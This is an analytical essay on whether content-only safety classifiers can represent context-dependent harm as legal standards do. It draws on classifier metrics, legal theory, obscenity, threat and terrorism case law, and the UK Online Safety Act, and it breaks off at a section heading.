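# Can safety classifiers represent context-dependent harm the way legal standards do?

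## What does it mean to represent context-dependent harm?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, images or video for harm or rule-breaking, so that a larger system can block, label, restrict or allow the content. Social media companies run these classifiers on what people upload. AI companies run them on users' questions to an assistant and on the assistant's answers, often using a guard model, which is a safety classifier built from a language model. The input is usually only the content.

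Courts and human moderators consider context as well as the content itself. Whether a picture of a dead body counts as reporting, evidence, art or incitement depends on who posts it, to whom, for what purpose, with what caption, and within what larger work. *Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2019), a report Cambridge Consultants wrote for the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguished between harm that is evident from the content alone and harm that depends on context. The consultants thought a system could generally detect images of child abuse without knowing who had posted them, but that identifying bullying often requires full knowledge of how the people involved have dealt with each other.

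### One clip, four posts

Suppose a terrorist group bombs a shopping street and a resident films the aftermath, including two bodies. Four accounts then publicly post the same file. A news outlet captions it with the place, the date and the number of dead. A human rights archive adds a case number, coordinates and the time of filming. A supporter of the attackers writes that the people there deserved it and that more attacks should follow. An account that collects gore videos writes "wait for the end" beside a laughing emoji.

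A court could tell all four apart, given evidence about who the posters are and what they meant. Whether it would treat them differently depends on the law. The European Union's 2021 regulation, as quoted in Tech Against Terrorism's *Definition of terrorist content*, covers material that glorifies terrorist activities, "including by disseminating material depicting a terrorist attack". It exempts material shared for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, summarises how the European Court of Human Rights decides whether speech incites violence or defends terrorism. The judges look at the content and context of the publication, its potential impact, and the personality and function of the speaker.

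Under that approach, the newsroom and the archive have a protected purpose, and the supporter has none. To convict the supporter of public provocation, a prosecutor would also have to prove terrorist intent and a danger that an attack may follow. The gore account is a harder case because it serves no protected purpose but doesn't praise the attack either. Its post would probably be lawful, at least under terrorism law, since the Strasbourg court protects expression that offends, shocks or disturbs.

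A platform reviewer would sort the posts differently. At YouTube, reviewers first check whether a video breaks the rules, then whether it has enough educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context to qualify for an exception. A title that promises to shock, or an emoji laid over injured people, makes an exception less likely, so a reviewer would group the gore account with the supporter. The newsroom and the archive are hard to tell apart because YouTube may not count what a channel's description says about its owner. YouTube also says it enforces its policies "regardless of the speaker" (*A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*).

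For graphic violence, YouTube requires the context to be in the video or audio itself, and these four posts use the same file. Read strictly, that requirement would disqualify the newsroom's and the archive's posts too. Their best chance of staying up is a discretionary public-interest exception, which can cover graphic footage from active war zones and humanitarian crises. If the attackers had filmed the clip themselves, an unmodified copy might get no exception, no matter who posted it.

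A content-only classifier cannot tell the four posts apart. The service described in OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* accepts text and images and returns a score for each of thirteen categories of harm. In the guide's example, the service flags a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence. The violence category covers "content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for purpose, although the sexual category has one for sex education and wellness. If an operator submits the same frame of the bombed street from each post, the service receives the same input four times and should return the same score each time. Where the right answers differ, at least one of the resulting decisions must be wrong, however good the model is. If the operator also sent the captions, the inputs would differ and the model could use them to distinguish the posts.

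### From input to score to action

*Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023) draws on interviews conducted for Ofcom with platforms and software vendors about how they build content classifiers. A project usually begins when the policy team adds or changes a rule. Data scientists then collect examples that fit the rule, and a human annotator usually labels each one. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the labels, measures the error and adjusts the model's internal weights, repeating this until the predictions stop improving.

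Once trained, the model gives each new input a score, commonly between 0 and 1. OpenAI defines its score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. A violence score of 0.86 therefore does not measure how bad the violence is or how likely the post is to break a law.

To act on scores, an operator picks a threshold above which the system takes some action. Google's tutorial *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false alarms but also catches less spam. If all four posts about the bombed street score 0.86, no threshold can separate them, since 0.8 catches all four and 0.9 releases them all.

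After a classifier scores content, a company can remove it, restrict it by age, add a warning or queue it for human review. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Most of the companies that Winder and colleagues interviewed keep a middle band of scores for uncertain cases and send that content to people. Companies also choose how wide to make this band. A company could make its model look flawless by widening the band until moderators handled every difficult case, but the cost of moderators prevents this.

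Four counts describe how well the flags match the labels. A true positive is a violating post that the classifier flags, and a false positive is an allowed post that it flags. A false negative is a violating post that it misses, and a true negative is an allowed post that it leaves alone. Removing or refusing allowed content is overblocking, and each instance is a false positive. The usual measures, as Google defines them, combine these counts:

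- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really violate: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to whichever is worse.

Now let the classifier flag all four posts, and score it against three different sets of labels.

| What the labels record | Violating posts | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
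|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clip depict violence? | all four | 0 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| Does the post break the platform's rules, after exceptions? | supporter, gore account | 2 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| Is the post unlawful terrorist content? | supporter | 3 | 1/4 | 1/1 | 0.40 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Its F1 falls from perfect to poor because the annotators answered different questions. Even the 0.67 in the middle row overstates its performance, since a system that flagged everything here would get the same score. Winder and colleagues heard that platforms aim for scores approaching 95%, and that some have used models with scores in the 70s.

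The base rate, the share of all posts that violate the rules, matters as much as the model. Suppose a classifier reviews 1,000 posts, catching 90% of those that violate and wrongly flagging 10% of the others. If 500 posts violate, it flags 450 of them and 50 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged posts that violate, is 90%. If only 10 violate, it flags 9 of them and 99 harmless ones, and precision drops to about 8%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 90% in both cases, although a system that flagged nothing would reach 99% in the second.

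### Rules, standards and the vehicle in the park

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. "No footage of dead bodies" is a rule because it specifies in advance which fact decides the result. "No footage of dead bodies without a serious journalistic purpose" contains a standard because whoever applies it must still judge what is serious. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. Rules typically take more resources to create, while standards tend to take more to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for adjudicators judging past conduct. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, so a prohibition with forty listed exceptions can still be a rule.

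By that test, a trained classifier looks like a rule, even if the people who labeled its training data were applying a standard. Its weights and threshold determine the result for every possible input before anyone posts anything. The rule is too complicated for anyone to write out, but applying it takes little computation per post, so it can be used on billions of posts.

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), is the classic account of where rules stop giving clear answers. Hart's example is a rule against vehicles in a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, airplanes and roller skates are doubtful cases. Hart called this doubt at the edges the "open texture" of law. Better drafting can reduce it but never remove it, because legislators work under two handicaps. One is "relative ignorance of fact", meaning that they cannot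 foresee every combination of circumstances. The other is "relative indeterminacy of aim", meaning that they have not decided how to weigh their aims in cases they did not foresee. Until a child brings an electric toy car to the park, nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure, and whoever rules on the toy car is the first to decide.

Hart called the habit of disguising that choice "formalism". A formalist picks a few features of the plain case and treats them as necessary and sufficient in every later case, which settles those cases "in advance, but also in the dark". A fair example is Facebook's removal of the photograph of a girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam because it showed child nudity. Ofcom's report lists the removal among the decisions that drew criticism.

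Some subjects suit rules. Hart's example is killing, which is so serious that it outweighs the surrounding circumstances, so lawmakers can forbid it outright and list a few exceptions, such as self-defence. What counts as reasonable care on the road varies too much between situations for this approach, so courts apply a standard of due care. Images of child abuse can be forbidden by a rule, as killing is, but war footage has to be judged mostly by its circumstances, as driving is.

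Hart also compared two ways of teaching a norm. A father can tell his son that every man must take off his hat in church, or he can take off his own and tell the boy to watch. The boy who watches has to work out which details matter, including whether he must use the same hand as his father or put his hat under the seat. A model that learns from labelled posts has a similar problem, while a model that works from a written policy is closer to the boy who was told the rule. Hart thought that stating the rule helps less than it seems to, because in borderline cases the person applying it must still judge whether the new case resembles the plain ones closely enough and in the respects that matter.

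The bombed street raises a different difficulty, which Lon Fuller put to Hart in 1958. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and asked whether the rule against vehicles keeps it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller had little disagreement with Hart about borderline cases, and was objecting to the idea that words alone can settle even the clear ones. The truck is obviously a vehicle, so the difficulty comes from its changed purpose in the park.

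The clip clearly depicts violence, just as Fuller's truck is clearly a vehicle. A good classifier should therefore give it a high score, and a review queue for middling scores would then miss it. That queue is a sensible way to handle borderline cases like Hart's roller skates. It helps the archive much less, because even a confident finding that the clip depicts violence does not decide the archive's case.

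### Four things "represent" could mean

People who ask whether a classifier can represent a legal distinction may be asking about facts, exceptions, results or reasons. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A classifier can reliably apply a legal test only if its input includes the facts the test depends on, such as the caption, the poster's role or the work a clip comes from. If the law treats two posts differently but the model receives identical inputs for both, no amount of training will enable it to distinguish them. Some facts, especially the poster's intent, may be unavailable to everyone at the time of posting, though a court can hear evidence about intent later.

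A classifier needs more than the facts to apply exceptions correctly. Its answer should change when a relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. Replacing the archive's caption with the supporter's should change the verdict, while changing the font should not. Adding a stock phrase should not be enough either. YouTube warns that "Don't try this at home" may not earn an exception unless the video also explains the potential harm, and a model that had only learned to look for the phrase would get this wrong.

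Reaching the same results as a court or a trained reviewer is the easiest of the four to measure, but a system can do it for bad reasons. Some of the platforms in Winder and colleagues' interviews rely mainly on metadata, since a user whom moderators have sanctioned before is likely to need moderating again. Among the four posts, this approach might well flag the supporter's and leave the newsroom's alone, but it would wrongly flag the archive's if the archive already had strikes for earlier war footage. The benchmark is also inconsistent. Winder and colleagues describe human moderation decisions as opinions, which can vary so much that companies need statistical tests to estimate the most likely correct answer.

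Reasons help the person who loses to contest a decision. If a reviewer tells the archive that its post lacked a place and a date, the archive can supply them or point to where they already were, but it cannot answer a score of 0.86 in that way. Engineers have tools that estimate which parts of an input contributed to a decision, but a heat map highlighting the blood in the picture would not help the archive, which never denied that the picture showed blood. European human rights law requires more of states. As FRA summarises the case law, legislation that gives officials discretion over fundamental rights must define the scope of that discretion clearly enough to protect people against arbitrary interference, and the Strasbourg court has repeatedly stressed the role of judges in checking limits on speech. A language model can produce sentences that look like reasons, but they would be worth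 contesting only if the decision rested on them, so that showing one to be false could change the result.

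## How do courts separate harmful depictions from art, education and reporting?

Much of the law on this question comes from cases about sexual material. The American test dates from *Miller v. California* (1973), in which the U.S. Supreme Court redefined obscenity, the class of sexual material that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect. A jury had convicted Marvin Miller of knowingly distributing obscene matter after he sent out unsolicited brochures advertising four illustrated books and a film, mostly through explicit pictures. The Court adopted the new definition by five votes to four and sent the conviction back to the California court to reconsider.

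### The three parts of the obscenity test

Under *Miller*, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

- An average person, judging by the community's present standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the "prurient" interest. California's statute described this as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion.
- The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
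- The work as a whole lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

A film can therefore arouse and offend a whole town and still be lawful if it has serious value. The word "serious" was new. A 1966 ruling about the novel *Fanny Hill* had required prosecutors to show that a work was "utterly without redeeming social value". Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that this made them prove a negative, which they could almost never do. Serious value is easier to disprove, and requiring it also stops publishers from protecting obscene work by adding a little respectable material. Burger cited an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not redeem an otherwise obscene book. YouTube's reviewers apply similar reasoning to stock warnings.

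Different people answer the different parts, and they measure against different things.

| Question | Who answers | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work appeal to the prurient interest? | Jury | The average person in the community |
| Is the depiction patently offensive? | Jury | The community's standards |
| Which sexual conduct does the offence cover? | Legislators, or state judges interpreting the statute | The state's own law |
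| Does the work lack serious value? | Jury | A reasonable person, whatever the local view |
| Does the conviction respect free speech? | Appellate judges, reviewing independently | The First Amendment |

Burger treated prurience and offensiveness as questions of fact. He thought the country was too big and diverse for a single answer, so people in Maine or Mississippi did not have to accept what people in Las Vegas tolerated. The jury in Miller applied California's standards, with help from a police officer who had surveyed opinion across the state. The "average person" standard also protects defendants, because jurors may not judge a work by its effect on an unusually sensitive person.

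The internet makes the community hard to identify. *Miller v. California*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia, describes the test as still dominant in state and federal prosecutions, but notes that in 2009 the federal appeals court for the western states required a national standard for obscenity online. In 2010, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, declined to follow that decision. An online service that runs one classifier with one threshold in effect applies one community's standard to all its users.

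The requirement to judge the work "as a whole" applies to both prurient appeal and value. It protects medical textbooks, which need graphic illustrations, and films with one explicit scene. But a court must first decide what counts as the work. Miller's conviction rested on the brochures, so the question was whether the brochures had serious value. They advertised books including *An Illustrated History of Pornography*, and a history could have serious value even if the brochure advertising it had none.

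How a seller presents a work can also matter. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Miller*, recalled that a publisher named Ginzburg went to prison for how he advertised his books and periodicals. The majority in Ginzburg's 1966 case had said that a seller's exclusive emphasis on the sexually provocative side of his publications could decide whether they were obscene, so the same pages might have been lawful from a seller who advertised them differently.

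### Why a majority cannot decide what counts as art

In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that jurors should judge a work's value by whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work as a whole, not by local opinion. Detectives in Rockford, Illinois, had bought magazines from two men who worked in adult bookstores, and the judges at both trials told jurors to consider how ordinary adults across the state would view the material. Justice Byron White wrote that this was an error on the question of value, because value does not vary with "the degree of local acceptance" a work has won, and a reasonable person may side with a minority. Justice Harry Blackmun added that a majority may not dictate to art critics, literary scholars or scientists what value they can find in a work.

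A survey can therefore help establish what a community finds offensive, but not that a work is worthless. Similarly, when several annotators vote on whether a picture is offensive, their majority is at least a rough estimate of a community standard, but using a majority vote to decide whether it is art relies on the kind of local verdict that *Pope* ruled out.

It is doubtful that jurors can do any better. Justice John Paul Stevens worried that a juror asked to imagine a reasonable person would imagine the majority instead. Justice Antonin Scalia joined White's opinion but thought an objective assessment of literary or artistic value "quite impossible", since accomplished people have found literature in Dada and art in the replication of a soup can. He thought all the opinions in the case showed a need to re-examine *Miller*, but the Court has not replaced the test.

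### When the harm lies in the making

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Paul Ferber, who sold two films of young boys in sexual acts. The jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under a separate section of the law that did not require obscenity. New York's highest court threw out the convictions because that section could also reach medical books and serious films. The Supreme Court reversed that decision.

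Obscenity law exists largely to protect people who might see the material, especially children and unwilling recipients. The justices focused instead on the child who is harmed to make a film like Ferber's. Each further copy adds to the child's injury because the film is a permanent record of the abuse, and each sale pays for more abuse. This harm doesn't depend on whether an average viewer finds the film arousing or offensive, or on whether the film has value. The Court quoted a New York legislator's remark that literary or artistic value is irrelevant to the abused child.

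Prosecutors in these cases therefore need not prove prurient appeal or patent offensiveness, and the court need not consider the material as a whole. They must still prove that the material visually depicts sexual conduct, as the statute defines it, by a real child below a stated age, and that the defendant had some guilty knowledge. This test is close to what Kaplow would call a rule. White justified it by arguing that the harm so outweighs any expressive interest "that no process of case-by-case adjudication is required".

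Even this rule does not forbid every picture of a naked child. The opinion repeats an earlier holding that nudity "without more" is protected expression. Under American law, the photograph of the girl fleeing napalm would be lawful even without an exception for news, because it shows no sexual conduct. Facebook's rule against child nudity was simpler than the legal rule and covered more images.

The justices disagreed about when a depiction's value or context should protect it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the state might be free to ban even valuable works, since a photographed child suffers the same harm whether the community calls the picture "edifying" or "tasteless". She also feared that an exception for serious value would invite more censorship, because officials would have to judge the value of the content. But she doubted that clinical pictures in a medical textbook, or pictures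 of rites that a culture widely approves, involve the same exploitation. Justice William Brennan would have protected any depiction that was itself a serious contribution to art, science or medicine. Stevens thought that a state could not punish someone for showing Ferber's own films to a legislative committee or to scientists studying behaviour. He argued that deciding whether speech is protected always requires some attention to "both its content and its context". The majority expected such cases to be a "tiny fraction" of the total and left later courts to decide them one at a time.

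In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the same reasoning applied to images made without real children. A 1996 statute had extended the federal ban to images that appeared to show minors, including computer-generated pictures and films with youthful-looking adults. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that such material "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Without a real child, courts no longer have the same reasons to disregard the work as a whole and its value, and prosecutors must again prove obscenity. Kennedy cited *Traffic*, *American Beauty* and the many films of *Romeo and Juliet* as works that explore themes the statute covered. If such a film contained one sufficiently graphic scene, anyone who owned it would have faced severe punishment, regardless of the film's merit.

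The majority also struck down a provision banning material advertised in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows minors. The way a work is presented can be evidence that it is obscene, as in the Ginzburg case. This provision went further, because one seller's false description would have made a film illegal for everyone who owned it afterwards, even if they had no part in the advertising.

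After *Ashcroft*, two identical pictures could in principle have different legal status if only one recorded the abuse of a real child. Congress had given the difficulty this creates for prosecutors as one reason for the ban. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring, left room for a new law if technology ever made it impossible to prove that real children were involved. Without waiting for that, Congress passed the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor and separately bans obscene drawings and cartoons of child abuse. The Act also made it a crime to offer or request material as child pornography, a provision the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Williams* (2008). The challenge in *Ashcroft* did not include pictures altered to put a real child into a sexual scene. Kennedy observed that such pictures affect the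 interests of real children and so are closer to the films in *Ferber*.

### Canada's change from merit to purpose

Canadian law also covers imaginary children, including those in drawings and stories, so more works depend on its defences. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted a statute that excused material with "artistic merit". Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin held that the defence protects any expression that a reasonable observer could view as art, and that any objectively established artistic value, however slight, is enough. Judges did not have to rate a work's quality, and the work did not have to satisfy community standards.

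McLachlin told judges deciding whether something is art to consider what its creator intended, although the creator's word would not settle the matter. They could also consider its form and content, its links to artistic traditions, expert opinion, and how its creator produced, displayed and distributed it. When the case went back to trial, the judge found that John Robin Sharpe's written stories had artistic merit and acquitted him on the charges about them, but convicted him of possessing illegal photographs.

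In 2005, Parliament replaced the defence, which had depended on the material itself, with one that depends on what the accused did with it. The act must have a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice or to science, medicine, education or art, and it must not pose an undue risk of harm to people under eighteen. So if a detective and a collector hold the same file, only the detective has a defence.

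Courts also look for evidence to support a claimed purpose. In *R. v. Katigbak* (2011), a man who had downloaded abuse images for years said that he was preparing an art exhibition about the exploitation of children. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial and explained that, for this defence, the accused must have had a genuine, good-faith reason. A reasonable person must also see an objective connection between what he did and his stated purpose, and between that purpose and a protected activity such as art. The judge therefore needs evidence about the man as well as the files, such as whether he had made any plans for the exhibition.

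### What a burning cross proves

Intent is a more pressing question in cases about threats. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered three men's cases under a Virginia law that prohibited burning a cross with intent to intimidate, either in public view or on another person's property. Barry Black had led a Ku Klux Klan rally on private land, with the owner's permission, where a cross was burned. Richard Elliott and Jonathan O'Mara had set fire to a cross in the yard of Elliott's neighbour, who had complained about a shooting range behind Elliott's house.

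A majority held that a state may forbid burning a cross with intent to intimidate. People have long burned crosses to signal coming violence, so legislators could single out this form of intimidation. But the statute also made the burning itself "prima facie evidence" of intent to intimidate, meaning evidence that is enough on its own unless rebutted. The judge at Black's trial told the jurors they could infer the required intent from the burning alone.

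Four justices, in an opinion by O'Connor, found that clause unconstitutional as the trial judge had explained it. A burning cross may be a threat, but it may also be a statement of ideology or group solidarity at a rally, which the First Amendment protects, however hateful. O'Connor noted that crosses have burned in the film *Mississippi Burning* and in a stage adaptation of Walter Scott's *The Lady of the Lake*. A jury could not tell from the burning alone whether a cross was lit at a rally or on a neighbour's lawn, or whether its audience was a crowd of sympathisers or a chosen victim. The clause also allowed a jury to convict any defendant who exercised his right not to put on a defence, and made conviction more likely even for a defendant who presented one. O'Connor called it a "shortcut" around all the contextual facts that show the purpose of a particular burning.

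Scalia read the clause more narrowly, as only allowing a prosecution to survive until the defendant offered some evidence in reply, after which the jury would weigh all the evidence. Using a classifier to remove every image of a burning cross as a threat would repeat the inference that O'Connor rejected. Sending each image to a reviewer would be closer to Scalia's reading, as long as the reviewer can hear from the person who posted it.

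The Virginia Supreme Court struck the "prima facie evidence" clause from the offence in 2004 and upheld the convictions of Elliott and O'Mara, but legislators have not removed the clause from the statute. In August 2026 the section's heading in the Code of Virginia, *Burning cross on property of another or public place*, still ended with "prima facie evidence of intent", and a text of the Code current to January 2025 prints the clause in full. Anyone who pasted that text into a model's instructions would give the model a presumption that the courts no longer allow.

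In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court later set recklessness as the minimum mental state for threat prosecutions in general. Prosecutors must prove at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Proving that an ordinary reader would find the words frightening is not enough by itself.

### Repeating hatred in order to expose it

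Journalists can repeat racist speech while knowing how hateful it is. In 1985 the Danish journalist Jens Olaf Jersild interviewed three members of a racist youth group, the Greenjackets, for a television news magazine. He cut several hours of recording to a few minutes and kept some of their abuse of Black people and immigrants. Danish courts convicted the three youths of making racist statements and Jersild of helping to spread them.

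In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to seven that Jersild's conviction violated his freedom of expression. The judges accepted that the youths' remarks were not protected. In assessing Jersild's conviction, they considered how he had prepared the item, its content, the context of the broadcast and its purpose. The presenter's introduction had placed the interview within a public debate about racism in Denmark. The programme was serious and intended for an informed audience, and Jersild had questioned the youths and brought out their social background and criminal records. The majority found that the item, taken as a whole, could not objectively have appeared to have the purpose of spreading racist ideas.

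Several dissenting judges thought the journalist should have done more to condemn the remarks. The majority answered that courts should not tell journalists which reporting techniques to use, and that news based on interviews is one of the press's most important tools. An explicit rebuttal therefore helps but is not essential. This is a problem for any system that looks for condemning words nearby, because an interviewer may expose a racist by calmly asking questions and letting him talk.

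German law deals with a similar problem by statute. Section 86a of the criminal code prohibits the public use of symbols of banned organisations, including the swastika. A provision known as the social-adequacy clause exempts acts that serve civic education, resistance to unconstitutional movements, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. Legislators moved the clause from section 86(3) to section 86(4) in 2021 but kept its list of purposes.

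The clause did not obviously cover a man who sold anti-fascist badges and shirts by mail order. Many of them showed a swastika with a line through it, or a figure throwing one into a bin. A court in Stuttgart convicted him because it feared that mass sales would make the symbol familiar again. The Federal Court of Justice acquitted him in March 2007. It narrowed the offence itself, so it did not need the clause. Under its ruling, using the symbol is not prohibited if the depiction makes opposition to the organisation and its ideology obvious and unambiguous.

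In the crossed-out swastika case, unusually, the deciding evidence was in the picture. A content-only classifier could learn to recognise the line that changes the symbol's meaning. Jersild's case is harder because its result depended on the introduction, the type of programme and the expected audience, none of which appear in a ten-second clip of a Greenjacket talking.

A symbol's shape alone is sometimes ambiguous. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, for example, use the swastika as a religious sign. An earlier version of the Code of Virginia made it an offence to place "a swastika" on places of worship and certain other buildings with intent to intimidate. By June 2026 the section, now called *Placing Nazi symbol or emblem on certain property with intent to intimidate*, referred to a "Hakenkreuz, hooked cross, or Nazi symbol or emblem". The new wording identifies the symbol by what it stands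 for, whereas the old wording relied entirely on the intent requirement to separate Nazi uses from religious ones.

### Terrorist content and "true purpose"

The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content applies to online services rather than to criminal defendants. Under Article 1(3), material is not terrorist content if it is disseminated for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. This exclusion extends to polemical or controversial views in public debate. The article also requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of the dissemination.

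That requirement matters because people can mislabel what they publish. The supporter of the attack on the shopping street could call his account a news service, and somebody would still have to work out whether he was reporting the bombing or celebrating it. According to the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the assessment should consider the nature and wording of statements, their context, and their potential to harm people's safety.

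The relevant purpose is that of the person who disseminates the material, which may differ from the maker's. Even if the bombers had filmed the attack to recruit followers, a newsroom could show their footage for a journalistic purpose. YouTube's rule on unmodified copies of such footage is stricter.

### The facts that decide these cases

Six kinds of fact recur in these judgments and statutes, in different combinations.

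| Fact | Where it mattered | How a court can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Jersild's broadcast; Canada's 2005 defence; Article 1(3) | Introduction, editing, caption, what the person did before and after |
| Mental element | *Black*, *Counterman* | Place, target, earlier dealings between the people, testimony |
| Audience | *Miller*, with its unwilling recipients | How and to whom the material went out |
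| Whole work | *Miller*, *Ashcroft*, Jersild's broadcast | The complete book, film or programme |
| Effect | *Ferber*; Canada's "undue risk" | Research on victims, expert evidence, the circumstances of release |
| Evidence from outside the content | Whether a real child was involved; whether experts see art | Production records, witnesses, experts |

Purpose is easy to confuse with the mental element of an offence. Jersild knew that the remarks were racist and meant to broadcast them, so he looked guilty on a narrow account of intent. He won because he was broadcasting them to inform viewers. Miller's conviction also required knowledge, but under California's statute he only had to know about the material he was distributing. A seller could know that and still sincerely believe that distributing it did good.

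American and Canadian courts also consider harmful effect at different stages. In *Ferber*, the justices accepted legislators' general finding that these films harm the children in them, so prosecutors don't have to prove it again for each film. Canadian judges have to consider the risk posed by the particular act. The American approach is far easier to automate because the legislature has already weighed the harm.

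The facts a court needs depend on the kind of harm. If making the image injures a child, the court needs to know who was photographed or filmed and can largely ignore the poster's reasons. If the harm is a threat, the court has to ask whom the speaker was addressing and with what intent. If the harm is recruitment to a cause, the speaker's purpose and the likely effect on viewers matter most. A general score for "sensitive imagery" combines these harms, so nobody can tell which missing fact would change the answer.

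### Are the tests too vague to be fair?

Four justices dissented in *Miller*, and their objection applies to most of the standards above. Douglas complained that the Court had written a new test that could send a man to prison for brochures he had mailed years earlier. He argued that nobody could have known in advance where the line was, so the criminal law had become "a trap". He called obscenity a "hodge-podge" that the justices themselves could not define precisely, and said many people would find the Song of Solomon obscene. The Court had recently struck down a city's ban on gathering on the pavement in a manner that annoyed passers-by, and Douglas could not see why "offensive" was any clearer than "annoying".

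Brennan's dissent carried particular weight because he had written several of the Court's earlier obscenity opinions. After sixteen years, he had concluded that no wording could separate obscene from protected material clearly enough. He dissented again in *Pope*, arguing that this vagueness denied publishers fair notice, eroded lawful speech through fear of prosecution, and harmed the courts themselves. The Court's own history supported his argument. The justices could not agree on a definition, so they had decided thirty-one cases by counting votes, reversing a conviction whenever five of them, each applying his own test, thought the material was protected. Burger admitted that this had made them "an unreviewable board of censorship for the 50 States".

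Burger replied that the Constitution does not require "god-like precision". Only hard-core sexual conduct that state law specifically defines can lead to a conviction, so dealers know roughly what puts them at risk. Every criminal statute has hard cases at the margin, and these do not make it void. Different juries may reach different results on the same material, but this happens with other crimes too, and the country accepts it as a consequence of having juries. Rules of evidence, the presumption of innocence and independent appellate review limit the resulting harm. Burger also pointed out that Brennan would still have let states keep obscene material from children and unwilling adults, without explaining how the line would be any clearer in those cases.

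*Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) gives some support to both sides. A Georgia jury had convicted a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the film did not show the hard-core conduct that *Miller* required. The requirement for specific conduct worked as Burger had promised, and so did independent review. But the manager had to go to the Supreme Court to establish that he could show an ordinary film, and a more cautious manager would have cancelled it.

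Burger's answer deals better with fair notice than with consistency. A dealer in hard-core pornography can hardly claim surprise, but hearing that juries differ does little to help an artist working near the line. Scalia made the point most sharply in *Pope*, where he wrote that even if consistent decisions about artistic value are sometimes possible, they are impossible "in the cases that matter". The standards are tolerable largely because a defendant can bring witnesses, argue about the whole work and appeal. They would be harder to defend if someone applied them to a stranger's upload in a second, without those procedures.

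Douglas had proposed that prosecutors first ask a civil court to declare a particular book or film obscene, and that only people who sold it after that ruling could face punishment. The ruling would make a vague law specific for that one work before anyone risked prison. In Kaplow's terms, the court would turn a standard into a rule one title at a time. This could work for a magazine that stays on sale for months, but it would do little for footage that a witness filmed this morning.

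## What does the law ask of a platform that must judge without a trial?

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 expects platforms to apply criminal law without a jury or the power to summon witnesses. They must have systems for swiftly taking down illegal content once they know about it, and content is illegal if it amounts to one of a long list of offences. Section 192 of the Act, headed *Providers' judgements about the status of content*, sets out how a platform should decide whether content is illegal. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026, version 3.0) applies this test to individual offences, from terrorism to animal cruelty.

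### Three questions and a low threshold

Under section 192, a company must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is. Ofcom's decision diagram splits this into three questions:

- Conduct: are there reasonable grounds to infer that someone did what the offence forbids?
- Mental element: are there reasonable grounds to infer the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intent, recklessness, dishonesty or knowledge?
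- Defence: are there reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, the company must remove the content. Otherwise, it has no duty under the Act to do so, although its own rules may still forbid the post.

This threshold is lower than the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", but nobody has put a number on it. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) describes opposite complaints about its draft. The Online Safety Act Network, which wanted a test based on the balance of probabilities, said that Ofcom had in effect kept the criminal standard. Google argued that a company can reasonably infer that content is illegal only when it can reasonably infer that a court would find it illegal. Ofcom rejected both arguments and said that what counts as reasonable grounds depends on the offence and the context. Engineers therefore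 have no official figure for converting the legal test into a classifier threshold.

The low threshold also helps the poster at the third question, because reasonable grounds for a defence are enough to keep a post up, even if a court might reject that defence. A single harm score cannot capture this because it doesn't separate doubt about the offence from evidence for a defence.

It is also unclear how to combine the answers. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the conduct and, given the conduct, a 70% probability to the state of mind. Each is more likely than not, but the probability of both is only 49%. Section 192 applies its test to "all elements" of the offence together, while Ofcom's diagram takes them one at a time, so two careful engineers could build different systems from the same law.

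### The same file from a different poster

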